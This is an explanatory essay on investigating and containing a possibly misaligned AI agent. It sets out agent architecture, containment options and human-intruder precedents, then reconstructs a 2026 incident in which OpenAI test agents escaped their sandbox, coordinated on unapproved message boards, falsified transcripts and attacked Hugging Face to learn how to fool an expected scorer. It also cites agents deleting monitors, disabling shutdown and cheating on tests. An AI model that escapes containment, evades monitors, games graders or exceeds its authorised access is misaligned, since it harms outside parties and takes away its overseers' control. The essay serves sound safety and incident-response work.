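# Investigating a Possibly Misaligned AI Agent Without Letting It Act

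## What it means to study an agent without letting it act

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model works through a task by itself, running commands, editing files or browsing the web. Sometimes an agent does something alarming, and nobody can tell at first whether it was confused, fell for a trick or knowingly went against its developer. Model forensics is the investigation of why a model took a particular concerning action. The agent under investigation is called a suspect agent, and its developer will often want it contained, meaning unable to affect the world, well before anyone knows why it acted. How agents work determines what an investigator can still learn once the agent is contained.

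The post *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, published on the Alignment Forum, a site where AI safety researchers publish, opens with a model that deletes the code monitoring its actions. If the model is a coding agent that was trying to speed up a slow program and mistook the monitoring for unnecessary code, the company can solve the problem cheaply with a filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them. If the agent meant to escape oversight, it will find a way around the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive protection. *Why did my model do that?*, by Aditya and Gerson, uses nearly the same case, a coding agent that plants a bug in its own monitoring code, and warns that what looks like proof of scheming may be a mistake by the agent.

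*Model Incrimination*, a paper on methods for telling the two explanations apart, starts from the premise that the act alone is not enough to decide between them. The Alignment Forum post lists ten alarming behaviours for which investigators later found a benign cause. In one, which resembles the case of the deleted monitor, models working on mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when instructed not to. The models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first, and the behaviour disappeared once the instructions made this clear. In another, Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4.5 invented web search results after testers had planted defamatory content about the company in the real ones. The model had taken the planted content for an attack and ignored it, as it had been trained to do. These cases were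 chosen to show that benign explanations exist, so they don't indicate how often alarming acts have one.

### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a model, which consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that are fixed by training and do not change while the agent works. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, which has to hold the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has read and written so far. Tools let the agent take actions such as running a command, searching the web or sending a message. The agent works on files. In many agents, memory is a set of notes that the agent saves to files and reads back in a later session. A program called the harness, or scaffolding, connects these parts.

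*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that the harness runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request, the standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns text that is either an answer for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness runs any requested command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model writes an answer.

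In the hypothetical case, the model wrote a line of text containing a delete command and the name of the monitoring file, and the harness deleted the file. If the harness had received that line and done nothing, the file would still exist, and an investigator could learn just as much from the line. Because the model only writes commands and the harness executes them, investigators can study an agent that cannot act.

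Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* takes the separation further. In the system it describes, every tool takes a name and an input and returns a string of text. The harness has no information about what produced the string, which could be a real computer, a phone or a video game emulator. The model also receives only the string, though it may infer the source from the contents. An investigator can therefore replace the real system behind a tool with a harmless substitute.

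The separation holds only where it is enforced. Bolin notes that the restrictions Codex places on its own command-line tool do not cover tools from outside servers, which must supply their own safeguards. An investigator who disconnects the command line but forgets a database connection leaves the agent a way to act. The agent can also act through people, for example when an engineer follows its advice.

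A harness can also record each step. The transcript is the ordered record of what the model read and wrote, including its reasoning and tool calls. Anthropic's hosted agents keep an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result, which is enough to reconstruct a whole run, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*. Not everyone has such a complete record. The user's copy of a Codex session contains a summary of the model's reasoning and an encrypted block that only OpenAI's servers can open. When a conversation outgrows the context window, Codex also replaces it with a shorter list of items, a step called compaction, so the text the model sees late in a run may differ from what it read at the start.

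### What happens inside the model

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number. A forward pass is one run of the model over a sequence of tokens. The network's layers process the numbers in turn and produce a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, so a delete command twenty tokens long takes twenty forward passes. A forward pass has no effect outside the computer unless something acts on its output.

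Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. Unlike the weights, they depend on the text, so they may carry information about what the model was representing at a particular moment. The model uses some of them, the keys and values, when later tokens refer back to earlier ones. The serving software stores these in the KV cache so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Bolin explains that Codex can reuse earlier computation only where the new prompt begins with exactly the same content as the old one. An investigator who has the weights and the exact tokens can recompute the activations and the cache, apart from small rounding differences, but can't recover the text this way if no one saved it.

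Most current agents also write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer or an action. Investigators usually read it first, because it suggests explanations that an outsider would not have thought of. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought plainly showed a plan to cheat on a test by skipping some of the checks. It also cites a finding from the same research that penalising a model for such thoughts can lead it to hide the behaviour, so a chain of thought that shows no misbehaviour is weaker evidence than one that does.

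### Misalignment and mistake

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) classifies a harmful act as misalignment if the system knew the act went against what its user or developer wanted, and as a mistake if it did not know. In the paper's example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid overloads and burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.

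Much then depends on the word "knew", which Shah and colleagues interpret very broadly. They call behaviour misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the model or its training. The model need not be able to put the factor into words; it is enough that researchers can train a probe, a small classifier, to detect it from the model's activations. An extrinsic reason lies in surroundings the system had no information about. For example, an assistant might joke about death with no information that the user is at a funeral.

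Shah and colleagues argue that because the reasons for misalignment are in the model, examining the model is enough to assess misalignment "for specific inputs", whereas understanding a mistake also requires looking at the wider situation. If they are right, an investigator may still be able to tell whether a contained agent is misaligned, but only with those inputs, including the text the agent had read.

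The definition's boundaries are unclear. It covers a lending system with a learned bias against minority applicants, and a model whose training led it to "honestly believe" that a harmful act is good. The invented search results could arguably fall on either side, since the model misread its situation but the misreading came from its training. The Alignment Forum post uses a narrower test, whether the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead anyway. Even this test may not have a single answer because, as the post concedes, one part of a network could drive an act while another part represents disapproval of it. The post avoids this problem by treating a motive as any simple factor that helps explain what a model does across many situations.

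The same scheme applies to an agent that was tricked. Ezell and colleagues discuss prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. If the agent thought the instructions were legitimate, it made a mistake, whatever the outsider intended. If it recognised that they came from an outsider and were harmful, but followed them anyway, the case looks more like misalignment.

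Other writers use "misaligned" to describe a standing tendency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a system misaligned if it has a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. One deleted file cannot establish a propensity, so an investigator who has explained the deletion must still find out whether the agent would do something similar elsewhere.

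### Five conditions for a suspect

An investigator can keep a suspect agent in any of five conditions, which differ in whether the model runs and what happens to its tool calls.

| Condition | Does the model compute? | What happens to a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Live tools, under watch | Yes | The harness carries it out |
| Frozen | No | The agent makes none |
| Simulated tools | Yes | A stand-in returns a recorded or invented result |
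| Forward passes only | Yes, over recorded text | The model writes nothing new, so it makes none |
| Weights sealed | No, and nobody can run it | The agent makes none |

If investigators leave an agent running with live tools, they can see what it does next in the real world, such as whether it goes back to its task, deletes a second monitor or covers up the first deletion. But it can do harm before they step in, and they may have little time. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported that the agents took less than 13 hours to get from running code in one place to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

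Freezing halts the agent and keeps its records, files and machine state as they were. The investigator can read the transcript, compare the files before and after, and see what the agent had been told about the monitoring code. The investigator can't see what the agent would have done under different instructions, because nothing runs. Freezing also doesn't stop programs the agent started on other machines, or anyone it sent a password to. It has to preserve the session, and killing the machine may not do that. In an early design of Anthropic's hosted agents, the log was stored in the same container as everything else, so a container crash lost the session. After Anthropic moved the log outside the container, a new harness could resume a run from its last recorded event.

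Replay means running the model again from a recorded point with its tools simulated or switched off. The investigator can then test whether the agent deletes the file again, and whether it still does so when the instructions say what the file is for. The Alignment Forum post lists the transcript and file system snapshots as the minimum needed, and suggests that a language model could stand in for outside services that cannot be rewound. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes such a model, which predicts what a terminal, a search engine or another tool would return to an agent. For simulated searches, the model is given the answer the agent is looking for, and checks that its invented results do not reveal that answer when the agent's query is about something else. Replay is dangerous if somebody has overlooked a connection to a real system. The results may also mislead, because a model that believes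 it is in a simulation may behave differently.

With forward passes alone, the investigator runs the recorded transcript through the model without letting it generate anything. This gives the activations at every token and the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. A probe might indicate whether the model represented the file as oversight just before it wrote the delete command, and the probabilities show how likely it was to write something else. The method cannot show the model taking a new action. Little harm is possible, but the weights must be unlocked on a running machine, where an intruder or a dishonest employee could copy them.

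Sealing the weights means encrypting or locking them so that nobody, including investigators, can run the model. Investigators can then study only the material already collected. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts and a dump of the agents' messages. The investigators could not query the main model in the July incident, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Sealing doesn't undo earlier damage or secure copies that were missed. OpenAI had locked down the weights of that model family by July 23, but it later identified one more saved version, which it shut down on July 29.

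That straggler points to a wider difficulty, which is that a single set of weights can run as thousands of agents at once, each with its own context and files. In the July tests OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on several models, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of those that took part in the attack were instances of one model. If a developer freezes the agent that deleted its monitor, the other instances keep working, and any of them may do the same if the cause lies in the weights they share. Sealing every copy of the weights stops them all, including those doing useful and harmless work. But the shared weights also help the investigation. A fresh instance with no tools, given the exact text that the suspect had read, is in almost the same position as the suspect was just before it wrote the delete command, so investigators can study that choice without letting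 the original agent continue.

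## Whether to stop the agent or keep watching

When a coding agent deletes the code that monitors it, the developer can halt it at once or leave it running for a while and record what it does. Security teams have faced the same choice with human intruders since the 1980s. They use the term "delayed containment" for leaving an intruder in the network to learn more before removing him. Their experience provides good arguments for both options, but some rest on facts about human intruders that aren't true of AI agents.

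### What watching an intruder can reveal

*Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes an intrusion at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, a research institute in California. In August 1986 an accounting program there could not balance its books because someone had added an account without a billing address. The staff removed the account, but the intruder remained in the system with a system manager's privileges. They decided to leave the system open, print everything he typed and trace his connections. Over the next ten months they watched him attack about 450 computers, most of them at military and defence contractor sites, and enter more than 30.

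If the staff had locked the intruder out in the first week, they would probably have kept wrongly suspecting a student prankster from the nearby university. For a long time they could not make sense of clues such as his occasional German passwords. The printouts showed him searching files for words like "nuclear" and "norad", and the traces led to Germany. His connections were too short for technicians to find the exact telephone, so the staff wrote fake files about the Strategic Defense Initiative, a US missile defence programme. The files included a form letter from a fictitious secretary offering more documents by post. The intruder spent more than an hour reading the files, long enough for the technicians to complete the trace. A few months later someone in the United States wrote to the secretary asking for the documents, which exposed a contact nobody had known about.

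Stoll also doubts that an early lockout would have worked. The laboratory could hardly change every password on its hundreds of networked computers, and the intruder might have left hidden ways back in. The intruder once created an account on an obscure machine and didn't touch it for six months. Elsewhere he hid programs in a system library and used them almost a year later to regain control, although the original hole had been patched by then. He had other routes to the military network, so locking him out would mainly have stopped the laboratory from watching him.

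A clumsy attempt to remove an intruder can also warn him. This one searched the staff's email for signs that they had noticed him and disconnected whenever he saw a system manager logged on. The staff discussed him by telephone and planted false emails to reassure him. Stoll concludes that shutting out an intruder as soon as he is discovered "may be a premature reflex".

### What watching can cost

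While the laboratory watched, the intruder could attack other people's computers. Stoll asks whether this made the laboratory a party to the attacks and legally responsible for the damage. The staff tried to limit the damage. An alarm paged an operator whenever someone used a stolen account, and the operator could disconnect the intruder or disable a command if he began deleting files. When he seemed to be downloading something sensitive, the operator could add noise to the line to make it look like a network fault.

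These precautions depended on the operator recognising what was dangerous. Before the staff detected him, the intruder had entered a computer that controlled a medical experiment in real time, and Stoll thinks a patient could have been severely injured. This isn't evidence against the later decision to watch him. But the intruder apparently believed he was damaging nothing, and someone reading his keystrokes could have made the same mistake.

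The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which held background files on people with security clearances, had a worse experience in 2014. It learned in March that a hacker was taking data from its network, and it monitored him until late May, according to SecurityWeek. By then he was getting close to the background files. CBS News quotes an official who told investigators that "the risk of kicking them out too early had come and gone." OPM evicted him on May 27. But a second hacker had logged in on May 7 with a contractor's credentials and installed a backdoor, according to Krebs on Security (2016), and the eviction did not remove this second hacker. He later stole background investigations, personnel files and fingerprints, and nobody detected that breach until April 2015.

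The delay may not have caused the theft, because the second hacker had working credentials that evicting the first one in March would not have cancelled. But the agency learned little about the rest of its network by watching one intruder. Both hackers were in the network at the same time for 20 days, and at the end of that period the agency was confident that it had dealt with the problem.

Some defenders have tried to watch from a safer position. In January 1991 an intruder asked a gateway computer at AT&T for its password file, and Bill Cheswick, who helped run the machine, sent him a fake one. *An Evening with Berferd* (Cheswick, 1994) describes how, when the intruder then tried to add an account, Cheswick pretended that the computer was very slow and badly run, and answered some of the commands by hand. At 1:55 one morning the intruder sent a command to erase every file on the machine.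 It had no effect because the computer he thought he controlled did not exist. Logs showed that he did wipe the files on other machines, where his commands were real.

Cheswick's team later built the Jail, a closed-off area of a real computer, and stocked it with tempting files. It protected AT&T, but the intruder could still connect from it to the outside. He attacked about a hundred sites from the Jail and broke into none of them, and only three noticed. Administrators at the targeted sites asked Cheswick to keep the Jail open because they preferred a log of the attacks to guesswork. AT&T's management, which had never supported the arrangement, wanted it closed, and he shut it on May 3. The intruder moved to a hacked computer in Sweden. An investigator who gives a suspect agent a sandbox with a working internet connection would be repeating this arrangement, and the agent might break into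 some of its targets.

### The official guidance

In 2012 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a firm position against most watching. NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, in its second revision, gives six criteria for choosing a containment strategy:

- the potential damage and theft
- the need to preserve evidence
- whether services must stay available
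- the time and resources the strategy takes
- how fully it contains the incident
- how long the measure is meant to last

The criteria have no weights, so two teams could apply them to the same incident and reach different decisions. But NIST said a team should monitor an attacker only by redirecting him to a sandbox to gather more evidence, and only after talking to its lawyers. The Berkeley staff's ten months of monitoring would have broken this rule. NIST warned that an organisation that knew about a compromise and let it continue might be liable if the attacker used its system against others. It also called delayed containment "dangerous" because the attacker could gain more access or compromise more systems.

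NIST also warned that containment can cause damage. For example, a malicious program on an infected computer might regularly contact another machine, and overwrite or encrypt the hard drive if that contact fails because the team has unplugged the network cable. An agent could leave behind a script that works the same way even after the agent can no longer run, which is a reason to choose carefully how to stop it. NIST recommended collecting evidence as soon as anyone suspects an incident, and said an initial snapshot of the system may do more good than most other steps at that stage.

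The third revision replaced this guidance in April 2025. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, advise organisations to balance recovering quickly against observing the attacker or investigating more thoroughly. They keep the advice to consult the legal department before using a sandbox and still warn that an intentional delay can be dangerous. The passage no longer includes the ban on other kinds of monitoring or the sentence about liability. These omissions don't necessarily mean that NIST now approves of other kinds of monitoring. The new document is less specific throughout, and Nelson and colleagues explain that the details of incident response change too often and vary too much for a single static publication.

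They also suggest letting software do some containment automatically, for example by halting an infected container (the isolated package in which a program runs). A developer who set this up for agents would be deciding in advance to stop the agent in those cases rather than keep watching it, which may be sensible if nobody could decide fast enough at the time.

### A formal rule for ejecting an intruder

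None of this guidance covers when watching stops being worthwhile for a defender. *Optimal Timing in Dynamic and Robust Attacker Engagement During Advanced Persistent Threats* (Pawlick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017) derives an answer from a mathematical model. In the model, an intruder moves at random through a network of ordinary systems and honeypots, which are decoys that record what he does. Only the defender can tell the two apart. The defender gains information only while the intruder is in a honeypot, and suffers harm while he is in an ordinary system. There is a fixed amount to learn about him, so each honeypot visit leaves less to learn.

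The defender should let an intruder stay in a honeypot until there is nothing left to learn. If the intruder is in an ordinary system, the defender should eject him once the harm he is likely to do before he next enters a honeypot outweighs the value of the remaining information.

The threshold is easy to calculate in the simple case where honeypots cost nothing to run and one more honeypot visit would reveal everything that remains. Let *p* be the share of systems that are ordinary, *T* the hours the intruder spends in each system and *c* the harm he does per hour in an ordinary one. Counting the one he is in now, he will pass through 1/(1 − *p*) ordinary systems on average before he reaches a honeypot. The expected harm, and therefore the threshold, is

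*cT* / (1 − *p*).

Pawlick and colleagues simulate a network with 16 ordinary systems and four honeypots, so *p* is 0.8. Suppose, for illustration, that the intruder spends an hour in each system and does $10,000 of harm per hour in ordinary ones, while an hour in a honeypot yields up to $100,000 worth of information. The defender should expect five ordinary systems and $50,000 of harm before the next honeypot, and should eject the intruder once the remaining information is worth less than that. If half the systems were honeypots, the threshold would fall to $20,000. (A remark in the paper has the threshold falling as the share of ordinary systems rises, but the paper's own formula gives the opposite.)

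The defender should also eject the intruder from any ordinary system immediately, however much is left to learn, if the harm he does between one honeypot and the next is at least as great as the value of a honeypot visit. With the same figures and 16 ordinary systems, he passes through four of them on average between honeypots, so the defender should eject him if the harm reaches $25,000 an hour.

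The policy gives the best average result, but in one of five simulated attacks the intruder stayed in ordinary systems for a long time and the defender took heavy losses. In the model, harm also accumulates at a steady hourly rate, which poorly describes an intruder who does nothing for a week and then destroys a database. The most important assumption for AI agents is that the defender learns nothing more after ejecting the intruder, but a developer who freezes an agent still has the transcript, the files and, in most cases, the weights.

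### The value of one more hour

A simpler rule can take account of what the developer keeps. Watching for one more hour pays only if

*q*(1 − *r*)*V* > *hL*.

Here *q* is the chance that the hour yields a diagnosis (an explanation of why the agent acted), *V* is the value of that diagnosis, and *r* is the share of that knowledge a frozen copy would provide anyway. *h* is the chance of serious harm during the hour, and *L* is the loss from that harm, including any liability to outsiders.

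The following figures are illustrative. Suppose *q* is 5%, *V* is $1 million, *r* is 0, *h* is 2% and *L* is $5 million. The expected gain from watching is 5% of $1 million, or $50,000. The expected harm is 2% of $5 million, or $100,000, so the developer should stop the agent. The table shows the net result of watching for an hour with other values of *h* and *r*.

| Share a frozen copy would give (*r*) | Expected gain | Net result if *h* = 2% | Net result if *h* = 0.5% | Net result if *h* = 0.1% |
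|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | −$50,000 | +$25,000 | +$45,000 |
| 50% | $25,000 | −$75,000 | $0 | +$20,000 |
| 80% | $10,000 | −$90,000 | −$15,000 | +$5,000 |
| 95% | $2,500 | −$97,500 | −$22,500 | −$2,500 |

If a frozen copy of the agent provides none of the knowledge that watching would, it is worth continuing to watch the agent as long as the hourly chance of serious harm is below 1%. If the copy provides 95% of that knowledge, the limit drops to 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

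Someone who favours watching could reply that $1 million is far too low for *V*. If the agent is working against its developer, a diagnosis might prevent a disaster involving every later model trained the same way. If *V* is $100 million and the other figures stay the same, the expected gain is $5 million an hour, and watching is worthwhile unless a frozen copy would provide at least 98% of the knowledge. But an agent that might cause a disaster later might also cause one in the next hour, so a developer who increases *V* for this reason should usually increase *h* or *L* too.

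The rule has other weaknesses. It covers only the next hour, and almost any single hour at Berkeley would have failed the test, although the months together revealed a great deal. It leaves out the useful work a running agent does, which can be substantial if customers depend on it. It also treats learning and harm as separate events, but with live tools they may be the same event, because the clearest sign that the agent opposes oversight could be its deletion of a second monitor. In a sandbox, the investigator can see the attempt without losing the monitor, which lowers *h* and leaves *q* about the same, provided the agent doesn't notice the change.

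### What changes when the suspect is an AI agent

An investigator can replay an agent from its records to approximate how it would have behaved under different conditions. The laboratory could not rerun events from August 1986 to see whether its intruder would have behaved differently without the fake files, so *r* is much larger for an agent than it was for a human intruder.

Stopping the agent and replaying its run also suits the developer's question better. The Berkeley staff mostly wanted to find out who the intruder was, which they could learn only if he connected again. A developer already knows which model is involved and wants to know why the model acted as it did. Letting the live run continue shows only one way events could unfold, while replays with changed instructions can test one explanation against another.

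How much *r* rises depends on the records. Ezell and colleagues say that to find the cause of an incident, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. If the developer did not save the text that the agent had read, investigators may learn very little from a frozen copy. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *When the Playbook Breaks*, a guide to AI incidents by consultants at Deloitte, warn that the same malicious prompt may succeed in one session and fail in the next. They therefore recommend reconstructing events from logs instead of relying on reruns. This is a good reason to distrust a single rerun, but a weaker objection to running the system a hundred times. If the agent deletes the monitor in 30 of those reruns, and they are faithful enough to the original situation, investigators have still learned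 something about the agent.

Speed makes watching more dangerous. The Berkeley operator had time to read a pager, look at a screen and disconnect a man who was typing. An agent can issue its next command within seconds, and the person watching may not read it until after it has run. In principle, a faster agent also reveals more per hour, and if *q* and *h* both became ten times larger, the inequality would come out the same way. But people do not react ten times faster, so they can only record harm that they could once have prevented. In the model of Pawlick and colleagues, too, the worst intruder for the defender is one who moves as fast as possible, provided that his time in ordinary systems causes large enough losses. He reveals very little in each honeypot, so the defender has to let him through many ordinary systems to learn the same amount. In one of their examples, such an intruder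 reduces the defender's expected gain from about 3.0 units to 1.8.

Other instances of the same model add to the risk. Suppose 1,000 instances are running, and each has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of causing serious harm in the next hour. The chance that at least one does is about 9.5%. Watching more instances adds little knowledge, because a diagnosis of one is likely to apply to others with the same weights. A developer who wants to observe live behaviour therefore has little reason to leave them all running, and could stop all but one.

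Stopping is also more effective against an agent than against a person. When the Jail closed, the intruder carried on from Sweden, and AT&T couldn't reach him. A frozen agent can't continue from somewhere else unless it has already copied itself or left programs running on other machines. Freezing also gives the agent no warning it can use, because it computes nothing until someone restarts it. One of the best arguments for watching human intruders was that ejecting them had limited effect. That argument applies to an AI agent only if the agent has got beyond its developer's control.

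### Where watching still helps

A frozen copy holds what the agent had seen before it stopped, but not what other people or systems would have done next. If an outsider has been steering the agent through hidden instructions, the next instruction may be on a server that sends it only when the agent requests it. If the agent has rented a computer from an outside company, the developer may not be able to copy or rewind that computer. A simulated tool can return a plausible answer in these cases, but that answer isn't evidence about the real outsider or computer.

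Accomplices are the clearest example, and they can be other agents. Wijk and colleagues describe how, in the July attack on Hugging Face, the agents coordinated over several days on a shared message board nobody had approved. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff had advised that a test run need not stop. OpenAI took the service hosting an earlier board offline on July 5, and by July 8 agents had built another. Studying one frozen agent from early July would not have shown which agents would join the new board or what they would post on it.

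Even so, the developer can often freeze the agent and still watch the channel, by leaving the agent's mailbox or message board open and seeing who writes to it. The letter to the imaginary secretary reached Berkeley in this way, months after the intruder had read the fake files. However, an accomplice may become suspicious when the agent stops replying. Investigators could reply in its place, as Cheswick did for a computer that didn't exist, though another agent may be harder to fool than a man who blamed the oddities on a strange machine.

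If the investigation requires the live agent, the developer can still remove most of its ability to cause harm. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend containment in stages, so that a team can cut an agent's access to one outside service within minutes and leave the rest of the application running. An investigator who wants to see how an agent deals with an accomplice could keep the message board connected, replace every other tool with a simulated one, and have a person approve each message before the harness sends it. The remaining risk falls mostly on whoever receives the messages. Cheswick told the administrators of the targeted sites what was happening, and they chose to let the monitoring continue. A developer who keeps a suspect agent connected to someone else's system should give that system's owner the same choice.

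## What the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident showed

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to decide several times whether to stop agents whose behaviour it did not yet understand. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and it ran each agent on an isolated computer without direct internet access. It intended the agents to work alone, but they exchanged messages through an internal service that supplied software packages. They also got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

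Most of the attackers were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. In its technical report, OpenAI describes this model as similar in scale to its public model GPT-5.6 Sol, and says it trained the model for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other things. Nearly all the other attackers were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When OpenAI stopped the agents and when it let them continue

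The dates below come from the technical report, which gives times in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Situation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and notices forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handle the incident do not learn what the board means |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags unusual network activity, and responders trace it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
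| July 5 | The package service is down, and responders find that an intruder has administrator access | OpenAI takes the service offline, preserves its storage and revokes the agents' credentials |
| July 7 | OpenAI has rebuilt the service and closed the known route in | Testing resumes |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | None, because OpenAI does not know |
| July 19 | An alert at 12:03 points to OpenAI's own systems | Responders begin stopping the runs at 17:37 |
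| July 20 | Evidence links the agents to the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI blocks the test from running, cuts network access and informs Hugging Face |
| July 23 | The investigation continues | OpenAI reports the model family shut down and locks its weights |
| July 25 | The investigation continues | OpenAI stops all training and inference of the main model and models derived from it |

OpenAI does not explain the advice of June 27. Staff expect a hacking test to produce traffic that looks like an attack, so the alert may have seemed less alarming than it would have elsewhere. The responders also did not know that agents had gained administrator access to the package service the day before. They found evidence of this only on July 5, after the agents' own traffic had crashed the service.

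OpenAI treated what it found on July 5 as a security flaw. It closed the route the agents had used, told the software's maker and resumed testing two days later. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the technical report, OpenAI concedes that it had not yet understood what the message board and the internet access implied for containment and alignment. Closing one route had not removed the agents' reason to leave, and agents reached the internet again at 12:06 a.m. on July 8.

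At about 01:30 on July 12, in the middle of the attack, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same time, including the most important coordinators. Nobody has publicly explained why, but Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them. Activity on the board had fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data.

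The slow response on July 19 left agents running for five and a half hours between the alert and the first stops. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took full control of a machine in OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI does not say what its responders learned in those hours that they could not have learned from frozen agents.

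OpenAI reported that all workloads of the model family were shut down by July 23, yet it didn't stop training and inference of the main model until July 25. Perhaps it needed the extra time to find every job that used the model or a descendant of it. The saved version it found on July 29 suggests its inventory was incomplete.

### What responders saved and what they overwrote

OpenAI preserved the storage of the package service on July 5, but the next day it switched to a new, empty copy of the service, which cleared the message board. Its accounts do not make clear whether the preserved storage still holds the old messages. Wijk and colleagues saw none of these messages and only one transcript from before the switch, although agents had been leaving each other notes since May. OpenAI assured them that they were not missing any critical steps.

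On July 20, the responders copied the second message board. They also preserved files that the agents had stored on another company's platform, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation, which helped both companies realise that they were investigating the same attack. If OpenAI had deleted the files to contain the damage, it would have lost that clue.

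OpenAI also "reimaged" the machines that it knew agents had compromised. This means it reinstalled their software from a clean copy, which normally overwrites whatever an intruder left there. Imaging a disk, by contrast, means copying it for later study. OpenAI does not say whether anyone copied the disks or the memory before reimaging the machines, but copies may exist because CrowdStrike, a security company, was helping.

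Some evidence was lost before the responders acted. At 17:11 on July 19, a person or an agent deleted containers and storage volumes that agents had created. The responders began stopping runs 26 minutes later. The timeline does not identify who or what made the deletions.

### What the outside investigators had to work with

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could request data and question the company's researchers. They spoke with nine of the researchers at some length.

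Their understanding changed each time OpenAI gave them more data. They began with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries, and ended with about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries. The transcripts included the models' raw chains of thought. Of the 1.2 million entries, more than a million were fragments of files and about 63,000 were individual messages.

On their second visit, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators did not yet know that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. They also thought that "PHASEONE", a word that recurred in messages, meant a stage in a joint project. On the third visit, with a larger set of transcripts, they learned that it was an agent's name. Someone who read only their August 7 draft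 could not have noticed either problem.

To check how complete the final set was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and had AI agents search the transcripts for the author of each. The search found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages and a probable author for six more. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a little over 90% of the message-board activity from July 7 to July 13.

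The transcripts showed roughly when each agent started and finished, but had no timestamps for individual actions. The order of events matters when hundreds of agents influence one another, because an agent cannot have taken a plan from a message that nobody had posted yet. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent saw the time, for instance in the output of a command, and estimated the times of the actions in between. To test the method, they hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and predicted it from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours, and the test is weak evidence of accuracy over long stretches in which an agent saw no clock.

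The investigators had so much text to review that they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, and OpenAI could redact what the investigators published. Readers should consider both when judging the findings.

### What the agents' reasoning revealed

Wijk and colleagues had an AI classifier check between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that the agents understood they were doing something unintended. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and the investigators found none that concluded otherwise. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." If such statements reflect what the agents knew, the attack was misalignment and not a mistake. The sample is small for an attack by about 700 agents, but the agents' other behaviour is consistent with these findings. A search of all 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting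 a human, and none that tried.

The same agents were also badly mistaken about how their answers would be scored. Many had already worked out the answers to their tasks by cheating. They had read in the paper describing ExploitGym that an answer counts only if the agent obtained it through the intended flaw, so they expected the scorer, the program that marks the test, to check how they got their answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the agents could have submitted their answers for full marks. Instead, they attacked another company, largely to learn how to fool the check they expected.

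OpenAI and the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, both published accounts on August 26, but they emphasise different motives. OpenAI calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, though it also describes the agents' worries about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. They had an AI agent classify 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labelled about 60 as mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators did not check these labels in detail, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to separate.

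The difference affects what a developer should fix. Hiding the answers better would hinder an agent that is looking for them, but would do little to stop one that already has them and is trying to deceive the scorer.

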